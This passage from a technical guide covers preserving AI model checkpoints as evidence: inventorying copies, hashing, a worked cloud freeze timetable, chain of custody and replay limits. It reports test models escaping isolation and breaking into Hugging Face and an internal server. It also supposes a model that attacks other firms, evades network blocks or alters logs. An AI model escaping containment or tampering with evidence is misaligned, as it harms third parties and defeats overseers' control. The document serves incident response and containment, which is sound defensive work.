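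Backup catalogues usually list disks and dates but not files, so the team has to use the dates to work out which backups contain a checkpoint. Suppose a checkpoint arrived on a disk at noon on 3 March and somebody deleted it at noon on 20 March. If the service took a snapshot every night, 17 snapshots should contain the checkpoint. Later snapshots might also contain its data if the deleted file's blocks were still on the disk.

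Access logs can show how much of a model somebody downloaded. If the weights total 140 GB and one account downloaded that much in an evening, it probably has a complete copy. But somebody who took 5 GB a day would finish in 28 days without a noticeable spike, so the team should add up each account's downloads over the whole period. This works only if logging was on at the time and the logs still exist. The logs can't show what happened to the files after the download.

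### Matching files by checksum

If two files have the same strong checksum, their contents are almost certainly identical, whatever their names. Calculating a checksum requires reading the whole file, so at 1 GB per second, checking the 963 TB on the 504-GPU cluster's file system would take about 11 days.

Comparing sizes first is much faster, because files of different sizes can't be identical. But checkpoints from the same run usually have files of the same sizes, since the number of weights doesn't change. A size search on that cluster might have turned up hundreds of checkpoints, and the team would still have needed checksums to pick out the right one.

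Storage services often record a checksum when somebody uploads a file, which can save the team from reading the file again. But some services calculate the checksum of a large upload from its parts. Two programs that split the same file differently can then produce different checksums, so a mismatch doesn't prove that the files differ.

A more basic problem is that a checksum finds only exact copies. Suppose a file contains the weights 0.52, −0.27 and 0.91, and somebody compresses it by rounding each one to the nearest quarter. The new file contains 0.5, −0.25 and 1. The model may work almost as well, but the checksum is completely different. Other ordinary changes have the same effect:

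| Change | Does the file checksum still match? | What could reveal the copy? |
|---|---|---|
| Renaming or moving a file | Yes | Checksum |
| Splitting the weights into different files | No | Comparing the weights themselves |
| Using fewer bits per weight | No | Looking for very similar weights |
| Fine-tuning | No | Looking for similar weights, or training records |
| Converting text to tokens | No | Converting it back to text |
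| Encrypting a file before storing it | No | The key, or records of who made the copy |
| Downloading a file to a laptop | Yes, but only if someone can search the laptop | Access logs |

Rebuilding a checkpoint can change its checksum too. Han and colleagues note that replaying TierCheck's compressed updates doesn't reproduce the original model bit for bit. A mismatched checksum on a checkpoint rebuilt this way therefore doesn't necessarily mean that somebody tampered with it.

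Comparing the weights themselves would catch many of the copies that checksums miss, but the team would need to open each file, know its format and match up the layers, which is hard across a whole company's storage. This method also fails on encrypted files unless the team has the key.

### What the customer and the provider can each see

The customer knows what the files are, while the provider can see parts of the storage system that the customer can't. What each can usually find is:

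| Information | Customer | Provider |
|---|---|---|
| Which files make up the checkpoint | Yes, from training records | Usually only if the customer explains |
| Old versions, snapshots and backups in the customer's account | Yes, with the right permissions | Yes |
| The provider's own disaster backups | No | Yes |
| Copies in another customer's account | Only the settings or logs that point there | Yes, but it may not be free to search or disclose them |
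| Contents of files encrypted before upload | Yes, with the key | No |
| Copies on laptops or in another company's cloud | Only if someone reports them or a log points to them | No |

In the PocketOS case, for example, Railway could recover data that the customer couldn't find.

A provider can also learn about checkpoints without opening any files. Lablup found the 523 saves by looking for times when the cluster's machines together wrote more than 20 GB per second. If a company had lost its training logs, similar measurements could show when it saved each checkpoint and roughly how large each one was. They wouldn't show what the model could do or whether somebody later copied the file.

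Combining the two sets of records works better than relying on either alone. Early in the same project, training took more than eight hours to start instead of minutes. The application's logs showed only that it was slow, and the storage measurements didn't show which requests were responsible. The five organisations running the cluster found the cause by putting all their records on one timeline. Although this was a performance problem, a joint timeline should also help in finding copies. For example, it could link a burst of outgoing data in the provider's records to a particular job in the customer's.

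### Why an inventory can't prove that it is complete

A search that finds no copies doesn't prove that none exist. An encrypted copy may look like any other data, and somebody may have copied a downloaded file to a disk that has never been online.

A team can still estimate how many copies its search missed by having two groups search separately and comparing their lists. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by marking and releasing some animals and then checking how many in a second catch are marked. Suppose the first group finds 20 copies, the second finds 18, and 15 are on both lists. The second group found 15 of the first group's 20 copies, or 75%. If it also found 75% of all copies, there are 18 ÷ 0.75 = 24 in total. The two groups found 23 different copies between them, so about one is probably missing.

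This estimate assumes that the two searches are independent and that every copy is equally easy to find, which is unlikely. If both groups search only the company's cloud accounts, their lists could match perfectly even if there are ten more copies on engineers' laptops. The estimate is more useful as a warning, because if the lists overlap very little, the team has probably missed many copies.

Interviews can help find copies that leave no trace in the storage records. Engineers may mention that they sent a model to a colleague or tested it on a home computer, particularly if the company makes clear that it wants to find the copies rather than punish people for making them.

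The team should also record in the inventory which accounts it searched and when, which logs were missing, and which backups or encrypted files nobody could open, so others can judge how far to trust the inventory and where to look next. The team should repeat the search after stopping any jobs that make copies, because a program like the one in *Agaram 2.5B* could make the inventory out of date within two hours.

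## The order of steps in a freeze: a worked example

Locking copies, blocking access and capturing a running model all take time, and one step can undo another if they happen in the wrong order. Consider a hypothetical company that keeps a 70-billion-parameter model on Google Cloud. At 9 a.m. on a Thursday, it learns that the model's September checkpoint may have broken into another firm's systems during a test some weeks earlier. Nothing suggests that the model is still causing harm. The company's first search finds these copies:

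| Copy | Where it is | What could destroy or change it |
|---|---|---|
| September checkpoint, 84 files of 10 GB | Main bucket, with versioning on | Anyone with permission to delete old versions |
| August checkpoint, with the same file names | Soft-deleted in the main bucket | Permanent deletion at 9 a.m. on Saturday |
| Replica of the September checkpoint | A bucket in a second region, in the same project | That bucket's own lifecycle rule |
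| Shared copy of the September checkpoint | A partner's project | The partner's staff and settings |
| Nightly snapshots of a disk that held the September checkpoint | The company's project | The snapshot schedule |
| A newer, unsaved state of the model | Memory of eight training machines, with eight GPUs each | Further training, or switching off the machines |

A lifecycle rule deleted the August checkpoint five days ago under a seven-day soft-delete window, so the company has two days left to save it. Running the model requires only the master copy of the weights, which is 280 GB of each 840 GB checkpoint. The training machines started from the September checkpoint at 7:30 and save their progress to the main bucket every two hours.

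### A timetable

The company could work in the order below. The documented delays come from Google, and the working times are assumptions. A team that had never practised would probably be slower.

| Time | Step | Documented delay | Assumed working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9:00 | Stop automatic deletion | Up to 24 hours for lifecycle rules, up to 30 seconds for the soft-delete window | 10 minutes |
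| 9:10 | Restore the August checkpoint | Sometimes an hour or more before a bulk restore begins | 20 minutes, restoring files individually |
| 9:30 | Place holds on every version in both buckets | None | 10 minutes |
| 9:40 | Block access | Typically 2 minutes, potentially 7 or longer, and potentially hours for changes to groups | 20 minutes, including tests |
| 10:00 | Save the running model and take disk snapshots | None given | 30 minutes |
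| 10:30 | Stop the machines | None given | 15 minutes |
| 10:45 | List everything again and copy it to a separate project | None for listings | 3 hours |
| 13:45 | Disable the encryption key | Typically up to 1 minute, in exceptional cases several hours | 5 minutes |
| Friday 9:10 | List everything again | None for listings | 30 minutes |

Somebody should also call the partner at 9:00, because the company can't lock or block the partner's copy itself.

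### Why the steps come in this order

The administrator turns off automatic deletion first because it can destroy evidence without anyone deciding to, and because it takes time to stop. Google Cloud may keep applying the old lifecycle rules for up to 24 hours, so the administrator also raises the soft-delete window on both buckets to 90 days, which takes effect faster. If the old rule deletes a file on Thursday afternoon, the company will have 90 days to restore it. Snapshots don't have this protection, so the administrator stops their scheduled deletion too.

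S3 responds more quickly when someone disables a lifecycle rule. It also cancels any deletions the rule had already scheduled, according to AWS's *Setting a lifecycle configuration on a bucket*.

The longer window doesn't help the August checkpoint, which is the only copy with a fixed deadline. The administrator saves the list of soft-deleted files, with their dates, and restores each file by its generation number. The restored files have the same names as the September files, so they become the live versions and the September files become noncurrent. A program that requests a file by name will then get August's checkpoint.

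The restore has to come before the holds. Google Cloud warns that nobody can replace an object under a hold, and mentions no exception for versioned buckets. If the administrator put holds on September's files first, the restore might fail.

Nobody could read the August checkpoint while it was soft-deleted, but the restored copy is readable until the administrator blocks access about half an hour later. With two days left, the company could reasonably block access first, especially if it suspects an employee. However, restoring early gives the team time to ask Google for help if it finds that it lacks a permission or that a file is missing.

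The holds come next because a hold is part of an object's metadata, and Google Cloud lists metadata updates among the changes that apply immediately. Placing holds before removing access also protects the data from people who notice they are losing access, since some may still be able to send a delete command for a few minutes.

Google gives inconsistent figures for how long an access change takes to take effect. Its page on encryption keys gives a delay of seconds, and its page on storage gives about a minute. Google Cloud's *Access change propagation* gives a typical delay of two minutes and a possible delay of seven minutes or longer, or potentially hours if the administrator removes someone from a group. Terra is a research platform that runs on Google Cloud, and its *Delays in Google IAM permissions propagating* reports delays of a couple of minutes to, in rare cases, a few hours.

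The administrator should therefore edit the access policy directly and then keep trying to download a file from an ordinary employee's account until the download fails. In seven minutes, somebody could download about 52 GB at 1 gigabit per second, which is less than a fifth of the weights, or 525 GB at 10 gigabits per second, which is more than enough for all of them.

Some programs use their own storage keys, called HMAC keys, which need to be disabled separately, and this can take up to three minutes. Cached copies of files that were publicly readable also need separate attention, because they may remain available until their cache period ends.

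The training machines still need permission to write to storage, because the next step is to save their current state. At the 2.5 GB per second assumed earlier, an 840 GB save takes under six minutes. The program should save to a bucket in a new "evidence project", which the legal team controls and the engineers can't access. If the administrator had already disabled the encryption key, a save that depended on it would fail.

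Once the team has the save and the disk snapshots, it cancels any queued jobs and automatic restarts, then stops the machines.

The new listing should include a checkpoint that wasn't in the first search. The training program made a scheduled save at 9:30, and replication probably copied it to the second region. Google's listings update immediately, so any file that has finished uploading will appear. The team puts holds on the new files and copies everything to the evidence project.

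A locked retention policy of, say, 180 days on the evidence bucket would give the investigators the full 180 days, because the copies are new. The administrator can then disable the key for the original copies. On Friday morning, the administrator runs another listing to check whether the old lifecycle rule deleted anything during its last 24 hours. Doing this on Friday morning also leaves almost a day to repeat the August restore if something is wrong with it.

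### If the model is still causing harm

Now suppose the training machines are attacking another company at 9 a.m. One person can shut them down while another starts work on the buckets, so saving the August checkpoint needn't delay containment. Containment does conflict with preserving the contents of the machines' memory, because shutting them down immediately would erase it.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise investigators to start with the shortest-lived evidence they can reach, however useful the longer-lasting evidence might be. Here, that means the 90 minutes of training since 7:30 and the contents of main memory. If the attack began during those 90 minutes, the September checkpoint might behave differently, and investigators could fail to reproduce the incident.

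But the company may be unable to recover much of this evidence anyway. Dehghantanha and Homayoun say that recovering GPU memory usually requires tools installed before the incident. AWS's *Automate incident response and forensics* describes a system that automatically copies disks and main memory, but it also has to be set up in advance, and AWS says it isn't intended to produce electronic evidence. If the company has no such tools, waiting would gain it little beyond one more saved checkpoint.

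The case for containment first is that harm to other people can be irreversible and a model may become harder to stop. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, recommend rapid, flexible containment measures and warn that containment may not work if an AI system has gained control of significant resources before anyone detects the problem. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, makes containment part of the response wherever regaining control is still possible, even at extreme cost. A framework in AWS's *Appendix B*, a list of incident-response resources, puts containment before collecting evidence.

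Waiting can also destroy evidence. Further training changes the weights, and a model that has broken into the company's systems might alter the logs.

There is often a middle course, which is to cut the machines off from the network without switching them off. Packt's *A common approach to an infrastructure security incident*, from a textbook publisher, gives an order for a single AWS machine:

1. Record its details.
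2. Turn on protection against accidental termination.
3. Block its network traffic.
4. Remove it from any group that adds and removes machines automatically.
5. Take snapshots of its disks.

The fourth step matters because such a group might replace a machine that has stopped responding.

A large training run complicates this because the machines need to exchange data. Blocking all traffic could crash the program before it saves. The company could instead block everything except traffic among the eight machines and have each one save its share, about 105 GB, to its own virtual disk. The provider takes disk snapshots from outside the machine, so they don't depend on the machine's network connection.

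| Order | Evidence lost | Harm that continues |
|---|---|---|
| Capture, then stop | Little, unless the model is tampering with it | Everything, for the length of the capture |
| Cut off the network, capture, then stop | Live exchanges with outside systems | Anything inside the cut-off group of machines |
| Stop immediately | Memory, and all training since the last save | None from these machines |

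Cutting off the network first seems best if the company trusts the network block. If the model has already got around one, or has administrator access, somebody should stop the machines immediately and accept the loss. Otherwise, the company could allow perhaps ten minutes for the save and then stop the machines, even if the save hasn't finished.

The choice is easier for a model that is only serving users. Its weights don't change, so the stored checkpoint is the same model, and stopping the running copy loses only the requests in progress and any unsaved records of what it was doing.

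*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published by the AI company OpenAI, sets a time limit of this kind. The company's monitoring system pages staff when it finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, and staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Thirty minutes would be enough to save an 840 GB checkpoint several times over, but it is a long time to let an attack continue.

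OpenAI introduced these rules after models it was testing escaped their isolated environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and datasets. Earlier that month, OpenAI had found that its models had compromised an internal server that supplied software packages. It took the server offline, preserved its storage as evidence and revoked the models' credentials, which contained that part of the problem.

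After another alert on 19 July, OpenAI stopped the tests and reimaged the machines it knew were compromised, which replaced the contents of their disks. Its account of the initial response doesn't mention copying the disks first. Hugging Face also rebuilt its compromised machines, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Rebuilding a machine can destroy far more evidence than disconnecting it, and can usually wait until someone has taken a snapshot.

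### Testing the plan against four failures

Suppose that on Friday an automated script restores the company's usual settings, including the lifecycle rule. The holds stop the rule from deleting the checkpoints, but Google keeps checking the rule's conditions, and the deletion goes ahead once someone removes the hold. The team should check that the rule is off before releasing any hold, even months later. If the script also restarts the snapshot schedule, the holds won't protect the snapshots, so the team can restore each important snapshot to a disk in the evidence project and make a new snapshot there.

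An administrator who removes the holds on purpose is more dangerous. They could set the soft-delete window to zero, wait 30 seconds, remove the holds and delete every version in both buckets. Nothing in the original project would prevent this. The copies in the evidence project would survive, because this administrator has no access to them and nobody can shorten a locked retention policy. Until that copying finishes at 13:45, the company could still lose data that hasn't been copied, so it should remove administrators' powers at 9:40 along with everyone else's access.

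The plan is weakest if the company misses a copy in another account. Suppose the partner replicated its files to a second project last year and has since forgotten the copy. The company's holds and access policies have no effect there, and disabling the company's key won't help if the partner used its own. People could keep running the model while the company believed the freeze was complete.

Something similar happened within OpenAI's own systems. By 23 July, staff had reported that every workload using the model family involved was shut down, and OpenAI had locked the weights. On 29 July, it found another checkpoint from the same family, which had been getting little traffic, and shut it down. OpenAI later moved the family's checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began changing their encryption keys. A company with a partner should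 ask the partner to check its replication settings and confirm the result in writing. The company should also repeat its own searches for at least several weeks.

In the last test, somebody schedules the encryption key for destruction. The owner fixes the waiting period when creating the key, according to Google Cloud's *Key version states*, so they can't shorten it. But the owner may have chosen a period as short as one day.

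On an ordinary day, scheduling the key for destruction would make the programs that depend on it fail, and somebody would investigate. During a freeze, the company has already disabled the key, so nobody would notice. Somebody should check the key's state every day or set an alert. Cancelling the destruction returns the key to its disabled state, according to Google Cloud's *Key states*, so it doesn't reopen access. If nobody cancels it in time, the copies in the evidence project will still be readable, provided they use a different key, which that project's locked retention policy protects.

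### What the provider could do alone

All of this assumes that the company wants to cooperate. If it refuses, or if investigators don't trust it, Google's main public means of intervening is to suspend the project. The results for each copy would be quite different:

| Copy | Cooperating customer | Google alone, by suspending the project |
|---|---|---|
| September checkpoint and its replica | Locked and blocked, while other work continues | Blocked, along with everything else in the project |
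| August checkpoint | Restored on Thursday | May expire on Saturday, since Google doesn't say whether the soft-delete period stops |
| Partner's copy | Frozen if the partner agrees | Unaffected, unless Google also acts against the partner |
| Disk snapshots | Kept and copied | Blocked, but the schedule may still delete them |
| Unsaved model in memory | Saved before the machines stop | Probably lost when Google stops the machines |
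| Copies on laptops or in other clouds | Staff can help find them | Out of reach |

Google may have internal tools that would improve some of these results, such as a way to keep soft-deleted data longer.

Suspension does have the large advantage of taking control away from the customer. A dishonest administrator can cause the second and fourth failures in an open project, but not in a suspended one. Google can also suspend a project without warning, whereas a cooperative freeze begins with several people learning about it.

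The strongest arrangement would be for the company to save the running model and restore the August checkpoint while Google preserves its own records and looks for copies the company can't see. Investigators who suspect the company itself would need Google to act first. They would then probably lose the unsaved training, and they should ask Google about the August checkpoint the same day.

### What the storage costs

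This estimate prices the buckets at two cents per GB per month, from Noer and Roth's 2024 example, and assumes five cents for snapshots. Prices vary by region and storage class, so a team should replace both figures with the current list prices for its own regions. The estimate also assumes that replication copies the restored August files, and that the original snapshots and their copies take up 1,000 GB each.

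| Storage | Amount | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Main bucket: August, September and 9:30 checkpoints | 2,520 GB | $50.40 |
| Replica bucket: the same three | 2,520 GB | $50.40 |
| Evidence project: those three and the final save | 3,360 GB | $67.20 |
| Snapshots and their copies | 2,000 GB | $100.00 |
| Total | 10,400 GB | $268.00 |

Google Cloud charges the same rate for a noncurrent version as it did when the version was live. The soft-deleted August originals add about a dollar before they expire. Google Cloud restores files to its Standard storage class, even if they were in a cheaper one before. Copying between regions may cost extra.

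At this rate, seven months of storage would cost about $1,900. Keeping the training machines switched on to preserve their memory would cost $4,608 a day for the 64 GPUs, at an assumed $3 per GPU per hour. That is about as much as 17 months of storage.

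## Keeping the frozen copies usable as evidence

Suppose an investigator opens the hypothetical company's evidence project seven months after the freeze. The files are all there, but the investigator has to show that nobody has altered them since that Thursday, and also needs enough other material to run the model and understand what it does.

### Cryptographic hashes

A cryptographic hash is a checksum designed to make it practically impossible to find two different files with the same hash. A common type, SHA-256, always produces 64 characters, whether the file is one kilobyte or 10 GB. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different hash. If a file's hash matches the one recorded on the day of the freeze, the file is almost certainly unchanged.

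A hash check only works if the recorded hash is trustworthy. *Digital Evidence Preservation* (Guttman, White and Walraven, 2022), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists several ways to defeat the check. Somebody could alter the evidence before anyone hashes it, or alter it later and overwrite the stored hash. With older methods such as MD5 and SHA-1, they could also prepare two versions of a file that share a hash. The guide recommends hashing evidence as soon as possible after collecting it, and keeping the hashes where people with access to the evidence can't change them. Emailing the hashes to someone outside the team may be enough.

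### One manifest for 84 files

The September checkpoint has 84 files, so the company needs 84 hashes. It can record them in a list called a manifest:

1. List every file by its full name, in alphabetical order.
2. Next to each name, write the file's size, generation number and SHA-256 hash.
3. Save the list as a text file and calculate the SHA-256 hash of that file.
4. Send this last hash to someone outside the company.

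The last hash covers the whole checkpoint. If somebody alters one weight in file 37, that file no longer matches its line in the manifest. If they also update that line, the manifest no longer matches the hash held outside the company. Comparing the files with the manifest also reveals any that are missing, extra or renamed. At 1 GB per second, hashing all 840 GB takes 14 minutes.

When the company collects more evidence, it can include the previous manifest's hash in the new manifest. Nobody can then replace an early manifest without changing every later one. Guttman and colleagues call this a hash chain and recommend it. They think a blockchain would be too much work for most evidence units.

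Evidence can still be usable after a hash mismatch, because investigators may have another copy that matches. They can also hash each file in smaller blocks, so that a mismatch casts doubt on less data. With 10 MB blocks, one flipped bit would cast doubt on about 0.001% of the checkpoint instead of a whole 10 GB file. The 84,000 block hashes would take up only about 5 MB as text.

If two copies differ and there is no manifest, it may be unclear which one is damaged. The digital preservation service DuraCloud regularly compares SHA-256 reports from its main and replica buckets. According to DuraCloud's *Checksum Verification*, the first step after a mismatch is to look for the expected hash in earlier reports.

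### Why a storage service's own tag may not match

S3 gives every object a code called an ETag, which people often mistake for the MD5 hash of the file. This can be true for a file uploaded in one piece, but programs usually upload large files in parts. For a file with three parts, S3 calculates the ETag like this:

ETag = MD5( MD5(part 1) followed by MD5(part 2) followed by MD5(part 3) ), then "-3"

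For *I checked the ETag and SHA-256 of a file uploaded to S3*, the cloud consultancy Classmethod uploaded a file in parts of 8, 8 and 4 MiB. Neither the ETag nor the SHA-256 value that S3 stored matched the hash of the whole file. Both values ended in "-3", a useful warning that they were not whole-file hashes. S3 also writes SHA-256 values in a different notation from many desktop tools, so identical hashes can look different until someone converts one.

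Copying a file can change its stored checksum too. AWS's *Checking object integrity for data uploads in Amazon S3* explains that S3 may copy a file in a single operation even if it was uploaded in parts. A company that compares the checksums after moving evidence to another account could wrongly suspect tampering.

By default, S3 also stores a CRC-64 checksum, which does cover the whole file. CRC checksums are good at detecting accidental damage, but a forger can make an altered file match by adjusting a few bytes. AWS's *Amazon S3 now supports five additional checksum algorithms* (2026) announced support for SHA-512, among others, but S3 can't combine the parts' SHA or MD5 hashes into one for the whole file, as it can with CRC checksums.

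For a file uploaded in parts, the options are:

| Value | Does it match a hash of the whole file? | Does it resist forgery? |
|---|---|---|
| S3 ETag | No | Weakly, because it uses MD5 |
| SHA-256 value that S3 stores at upload | No | Yes, but checking it requires knowing the size of each part |
| CRC-64 value that S3 stores by default | Yes | No |
| CRC32C value that Google stores | Yes | No |
| SHA-256 hash from an S3 "Compute checksum" job | Yes | Yes |
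| SHA-256 hash that investigators calculate themselves | Yes | Yes |

S3's "Compute checksum" job reports the full SHA-256 hashes of stored files without anyone downloading the files, according to AWS's *Checking object integrity for data at rest in Amazon S3*. One job can cover billions of files. AWS's *Compute checksums* says the report can take a few hours, or up to a week for files in the slowest archive classes. The job checks only the latest version of each file unless the list of files it is given includes version IDs, so it could easily hash the wrong checkpoint. It also can't read files that S3 encrypted with a key the customer supplied with each request.

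Google Cloud's *Data validation and change detection with checksums* describes only CRC32C and MD5, and Google doesn't support MD5 for files uploaded in parts. The hypothetical company would therefore have to read its files and calculate the SHA-256 hashes itself. If Google decompresses a file during the download, the downloaded file's checksum won't match the stored one, so investigators should download compressed datasets in their stored form.

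### Chain of custody in the cloud

A matching hash shows that a file hasn't changed, but not where it came from or who could have copied it. The chain of custody records both. An entry might state that a named member of the legal team copied 84 files from the main bucket to the evidence project at 10:45 on Thursday, and include the manifest's hash and the case number. NIST's guidance on managing evidence includes an example form.

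ISO/IEC 27037 is the main international standard for identifying, collecting, acquiring and preserving digital evidence. ISO/IEC (2012) published it long before today's AI models, but it is still current, and ANSI's *INCITS/ISO/IEC 27037:2012(R2024)* (2024) is an identical US edition. Dehghantanha and Homayoun argue that such standards remain useful but don't describe checkpoints, prompts or records of an AI's actions in detail.

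Cloud storage makes custody harder to prove. *NIST Cloud Computing Forensic Reference Architecture* (Herman, Iorga and colleagues, 2024) draws on a list of 62 challenges for cloud investigations. Investigators can't make an exact copy of everything in the cloud, and they depend on the provider's competence and honesty when it collects data for them.

Microsoft has published a design that addresses some of this for virtual machines on Azure:

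1. A security team keeps a separate subscription that only it can access.
2. When somebody requests evidence, an automated script makes snapshots of the machine's disks.
3. The script copies the snapshots to a container under a legal hold, and to a temporary shared folder.
4. It calculates hashes from the temporary copies, then stores the hashes and the disk's encryption key in the team's own key vault.
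5. It deletes every copy of the snapshots except the one under the hold.

Only two people can change who has access. If investigators need a disk, one of the two creates a read-only link that works for eight hours and only from the investigators' network addresses. The team sends the encryption key separately.

Microsoft's claim that automating the transfer guarantees nobody altered the evidence seems too strong, because somebody who controls the script could change what it copies. The script also hashes the temporary copy rather than the preserved one, so it would be sensible to hash both and compare the results.

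### Which evidence disappears first

Investigators have long used an "order of volatility" to decide what to collect first, usually starting with a computer's memory and ending with archived data. In August 2026, Dehghantanha and Homayoun proposed a version for AI systems, from the shortest-lived evidence to the longest-lived:

| Order | Evidence | What recovering it usually requires |
|---|---|---|
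| 1 | Memory of the GPUs or other accelerators | Tools installed before the incident |
| 2 | The full text given to the model, including hidden instructions and retrieved documents | A log or interception at the time |
| 3 | Network traffic and tool commands in transit | A network recording already running |
| 4 | Main memory of the machines running the model | Standard memory tools, though these interpret AI software poorly |
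| 5 | Logs of requests and responses | Logging that was already on |
| 6 | Retrieval data, the documents an AI system searches for relevant text | A copy made before the documents change |
| 7 | Records of an AI agent's actions, and its saved memory | Software that keeps these records |
| 8 | Checkpoints and weights | Access to the developer's files |
| 9 | Training data and records of how the developer built the model | Access to the developer's files |

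Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that the evidence that lasts longest is often the hardest for those first affected to access. In their example of the financial firm, the AI provider holds the weights and training data, and the regulator later learns that the provider has updated the model.

The order is a helpful starting point, but a case may not follow it. Checkpoints rank as relatively stable, yet a training program that keeps only the latest three may delete one within hours, long before the logs expire. Investigators should check the actual expiry dates. Dehghantanha and Homayoun also acknowledge that nobody has tested their framework on a set of real investigations.

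### What a checkpoint needs beside it

To run a checkpoint and understand its role in an incident, investigators need other items, which may be in different accounts with different owners:

| Item | Why investigators need it | How the company could lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Model code and configuration | They define how the weights fit together | An engineer updates them |
| Tokenizer, which converts text to numbers and back | The wrong one can turn prompts into nonsense | A new version replaces the file |
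| Versions of the supporting software | Newer versions may not load the files, or may give different results | Somebody rebuilds the machine |
| Prompts and hidden instructions | They show what people asked the model to do | The logs expire |
| Tool records | They show what the model could do and what it did | The logs expire |
| Retrieval data | It may have influenced the model's answer | Somebody edits the documents |
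| Access logs | They show who read or copied the files | The logs expire |
| Encryption key | Nobody can read the files without it | Somebody schedules its deletion |

Logs have retention periods separate from the rules on the bucket that holds the checkpoint. Suppose a company keeps checkpoints for a year but deletes prompts after 30 days. If an incident happens on 1 June and the company freezes the checkpoint on 10 July, it still has the model but not the prompts from the day of the incident. Whoever freezes the checkpoint should therefore also stop automatic deletion in the logging systems and copy the existing logs to the evidence project. Herman and colleagues suggest digitally signed summaries of log files, which help reveal whether somebody has altered or deleted entries.

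Investigators also need to know which checkpoint was running at the time. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, dated record that links an action to the exact model, settings and retrieval data behind it. They say this is still missing. A company could partly provide it by having its software write the manifest's hash into every log entry, but investigators would still have to trust the software.

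### What checkpoints can reveal

In November 2026, Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues published *FALC* (Forensic AI Life Cycle), a catalogue of the evidence that an AI system produces. It divides the system's life cycle into seven stages, including acquiring data, developing the model and using it, and lists the traces each stage can leave.

According to Staeves and colleagues, training checkpoints can show how a model changed during training and came to be the way it is. The base model, which a team starts from before fine-tuning, helps show what the fine-tuning changed. Training settings and measurements can help explain the differences.

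A series of checkpoints is especially useful for dating a change in a model's behaviour. Suppose a company has 64 checkpoints from one run and the last one shows a dangerous behaviour. Investigators could test a checkpoint near the middle, work out which half contains the change, and repeat the process on that half. Six tests would identify the first checkpoint with the behaviour, provided the behaviour never disappeared after it emerged. If the company kept only the last three checkpoints, the change might predate all of them.

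Finding out why a model behaves as it does is much harder. Staeves and colleagues matched each type of evidence to the questions it might answer, and asked whether current methods are good enough. Standard methods can establish who was accountable, where data came from, and what an AI system did. But determining a model's intended purpose, or the effect of changed training settings, requires new techniques. Investigators can rarely tell from behaviour alone whether somebody deliberately gave a model a property.

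Staeves and colleagues therefore advise starting with ordinary documents, test results and version histories, and often treating the model itself as a last resort. Dehghantanha and Homayoun are more optimistic about what investigators can learn from weights, but they warn that the techniques are approximate and don't prove a cause. Both views are compatible with preserving the checkpoint early and analysing it late. Methods may improve during a long investigation, but investigators can use them only if the files still exist.

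FALC has had little testing. Staeves and colleagues applied it to one case, the US investigation of an Uber self-driving car crash, and matched 30 items from the public files to their catalogue. Most of the items were policies and procedures, and none was a checkpoint. The researchers also left out the stage in which a company retires a system. That stage produces deletion logs, backup expiry records and certificates of destruction, which anyone checking a freeze should keep.

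### Why a replay may behave differently

Investigators may want to give the preserved model the same prompt and see whether it repeats the behaviour. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list many reasons it might not, including different settings, changed retrieval data and updates by the provider.

One reason is that most AI systems choose their words partly at random. Suppose a model attempts something dangerous in 2% of runs. The chance of seeing no attempts in 100 runs is 0.98^100, or about 13%. Investigators would need about 150 runs to bring this below 5%, so a single replay that doesn't reproduce the behavior shows very little.

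Saving the random seed, the number that determines the sequence of random choices, helps but may not be enough to reproduce a model's output. GPUs can add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next, which changes the rounding. Suppose a machine rounds every result to three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100 and then adds another 0.4, it gets 100 both times. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then 101. Tiny differences like this can occasionally change a word, and everything the model writes after it.

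The outside world also changes, so a web page the model read during the incident may now be different. Investigators can partly solve this by replaying the recorded responses from websites and tools instead of contacting them again. This is also safer, because a model that broke into other systems might do so again. But if the model takes a different action during the replay, there may be no recorded response to give it.

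A successful replay shows that the model can behave that way under those conditions, but the behaviour in the original incident could have had another cause.

### Working copies and test restores

Investigators should do all this on a copy, because tests can alter files and the law may forbid changing the original system (see the next section). They can check the copy against the manifest before starting. Guttman and colleagues explain that a copy with a matching hash is identical to the original, so working on it doesn't weaken the evidence.

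The company should try restoring the evidence soon after the freeze, while the original machines and the engineers who know them are still available:

1. Copy the checkpoint to a machine with no internet connection.
2. Check every file against the manifest.
3. Load the model using only the preserved code, tokenizer and software.
4. Run a fixed set of harmless prompts and save the answers for later comparison.
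5. If investigators may want to continue training, check that the optimizer state loads too.

The third step can catch a missing file that hash checks wouldn't detect, such as the table left out of the *FlashNext-RL* checkpoint. That checkpoint would have matched its manifest, but the model wouldn't have run.

Evidence kept outside the cloud also needs repeated checks. Guttman and colleagues estimate that tape stays reliably readable for 20 years without power, but solid-state drives for less than one year. They accept hard disks for long-term storage in the text of their guide, but advise against them in a table that gives them less than two years. It would be safer to follow the table. For long cases, they also recommend preserving the software that reads unusual file formats.

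### When the account owner is under investigation

A company that controls both the evidence and the hashes could alter a file and then write a new manifest. So if the company is under investigation, someone independent should hold at least part of the evidence. This could be a court-appointed expert, a regulator or an outside evaluator that both sides accept.

| What the outside party holds | What this achieves | What could still go wrong |
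|---|---|---|
| The manifest's hash | Later changes become detectable | The company could destroy the files |
| An encrypted copy, with the key held elsewhere | The evidence survives if the company destroys its own copy | Somebody could lose the key |
| A readable copy | The outside party can also examine the model | Another usable copy of a dangerous model exists |

Sending the hash takes almost no effort and reveals nothing about the model, so the company could do it on the first day. For a dangerous or valuable model, an encrypted copy is probably the best next step. Guttman and colleagues describe protecting seized cryptocurrency by splitting a key between several people, and the same method would work here. If a regulator and an outside expert each held half of the key, neither could run the model alone. They should test the combined key before relying on it.

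The outside party should hold its copy in its own account, preferably with a different provider, and calculate its own hashes when the copy arrives. These hashes can't show whether the company altered the files before handing them over, but records from the company's provider can help. If the company replaced the September checkpoint after the incident, those records should include a later creation date for the new version, and perhaps a log of the upload.

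A late date isn't always suspicious, however. In the worked example, the restored August files have Thursday's date, so the outside party should also receive the listing the administrator saved before the restore, ideally with confirmation from Google.

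## Legal powers and duties to preserve data

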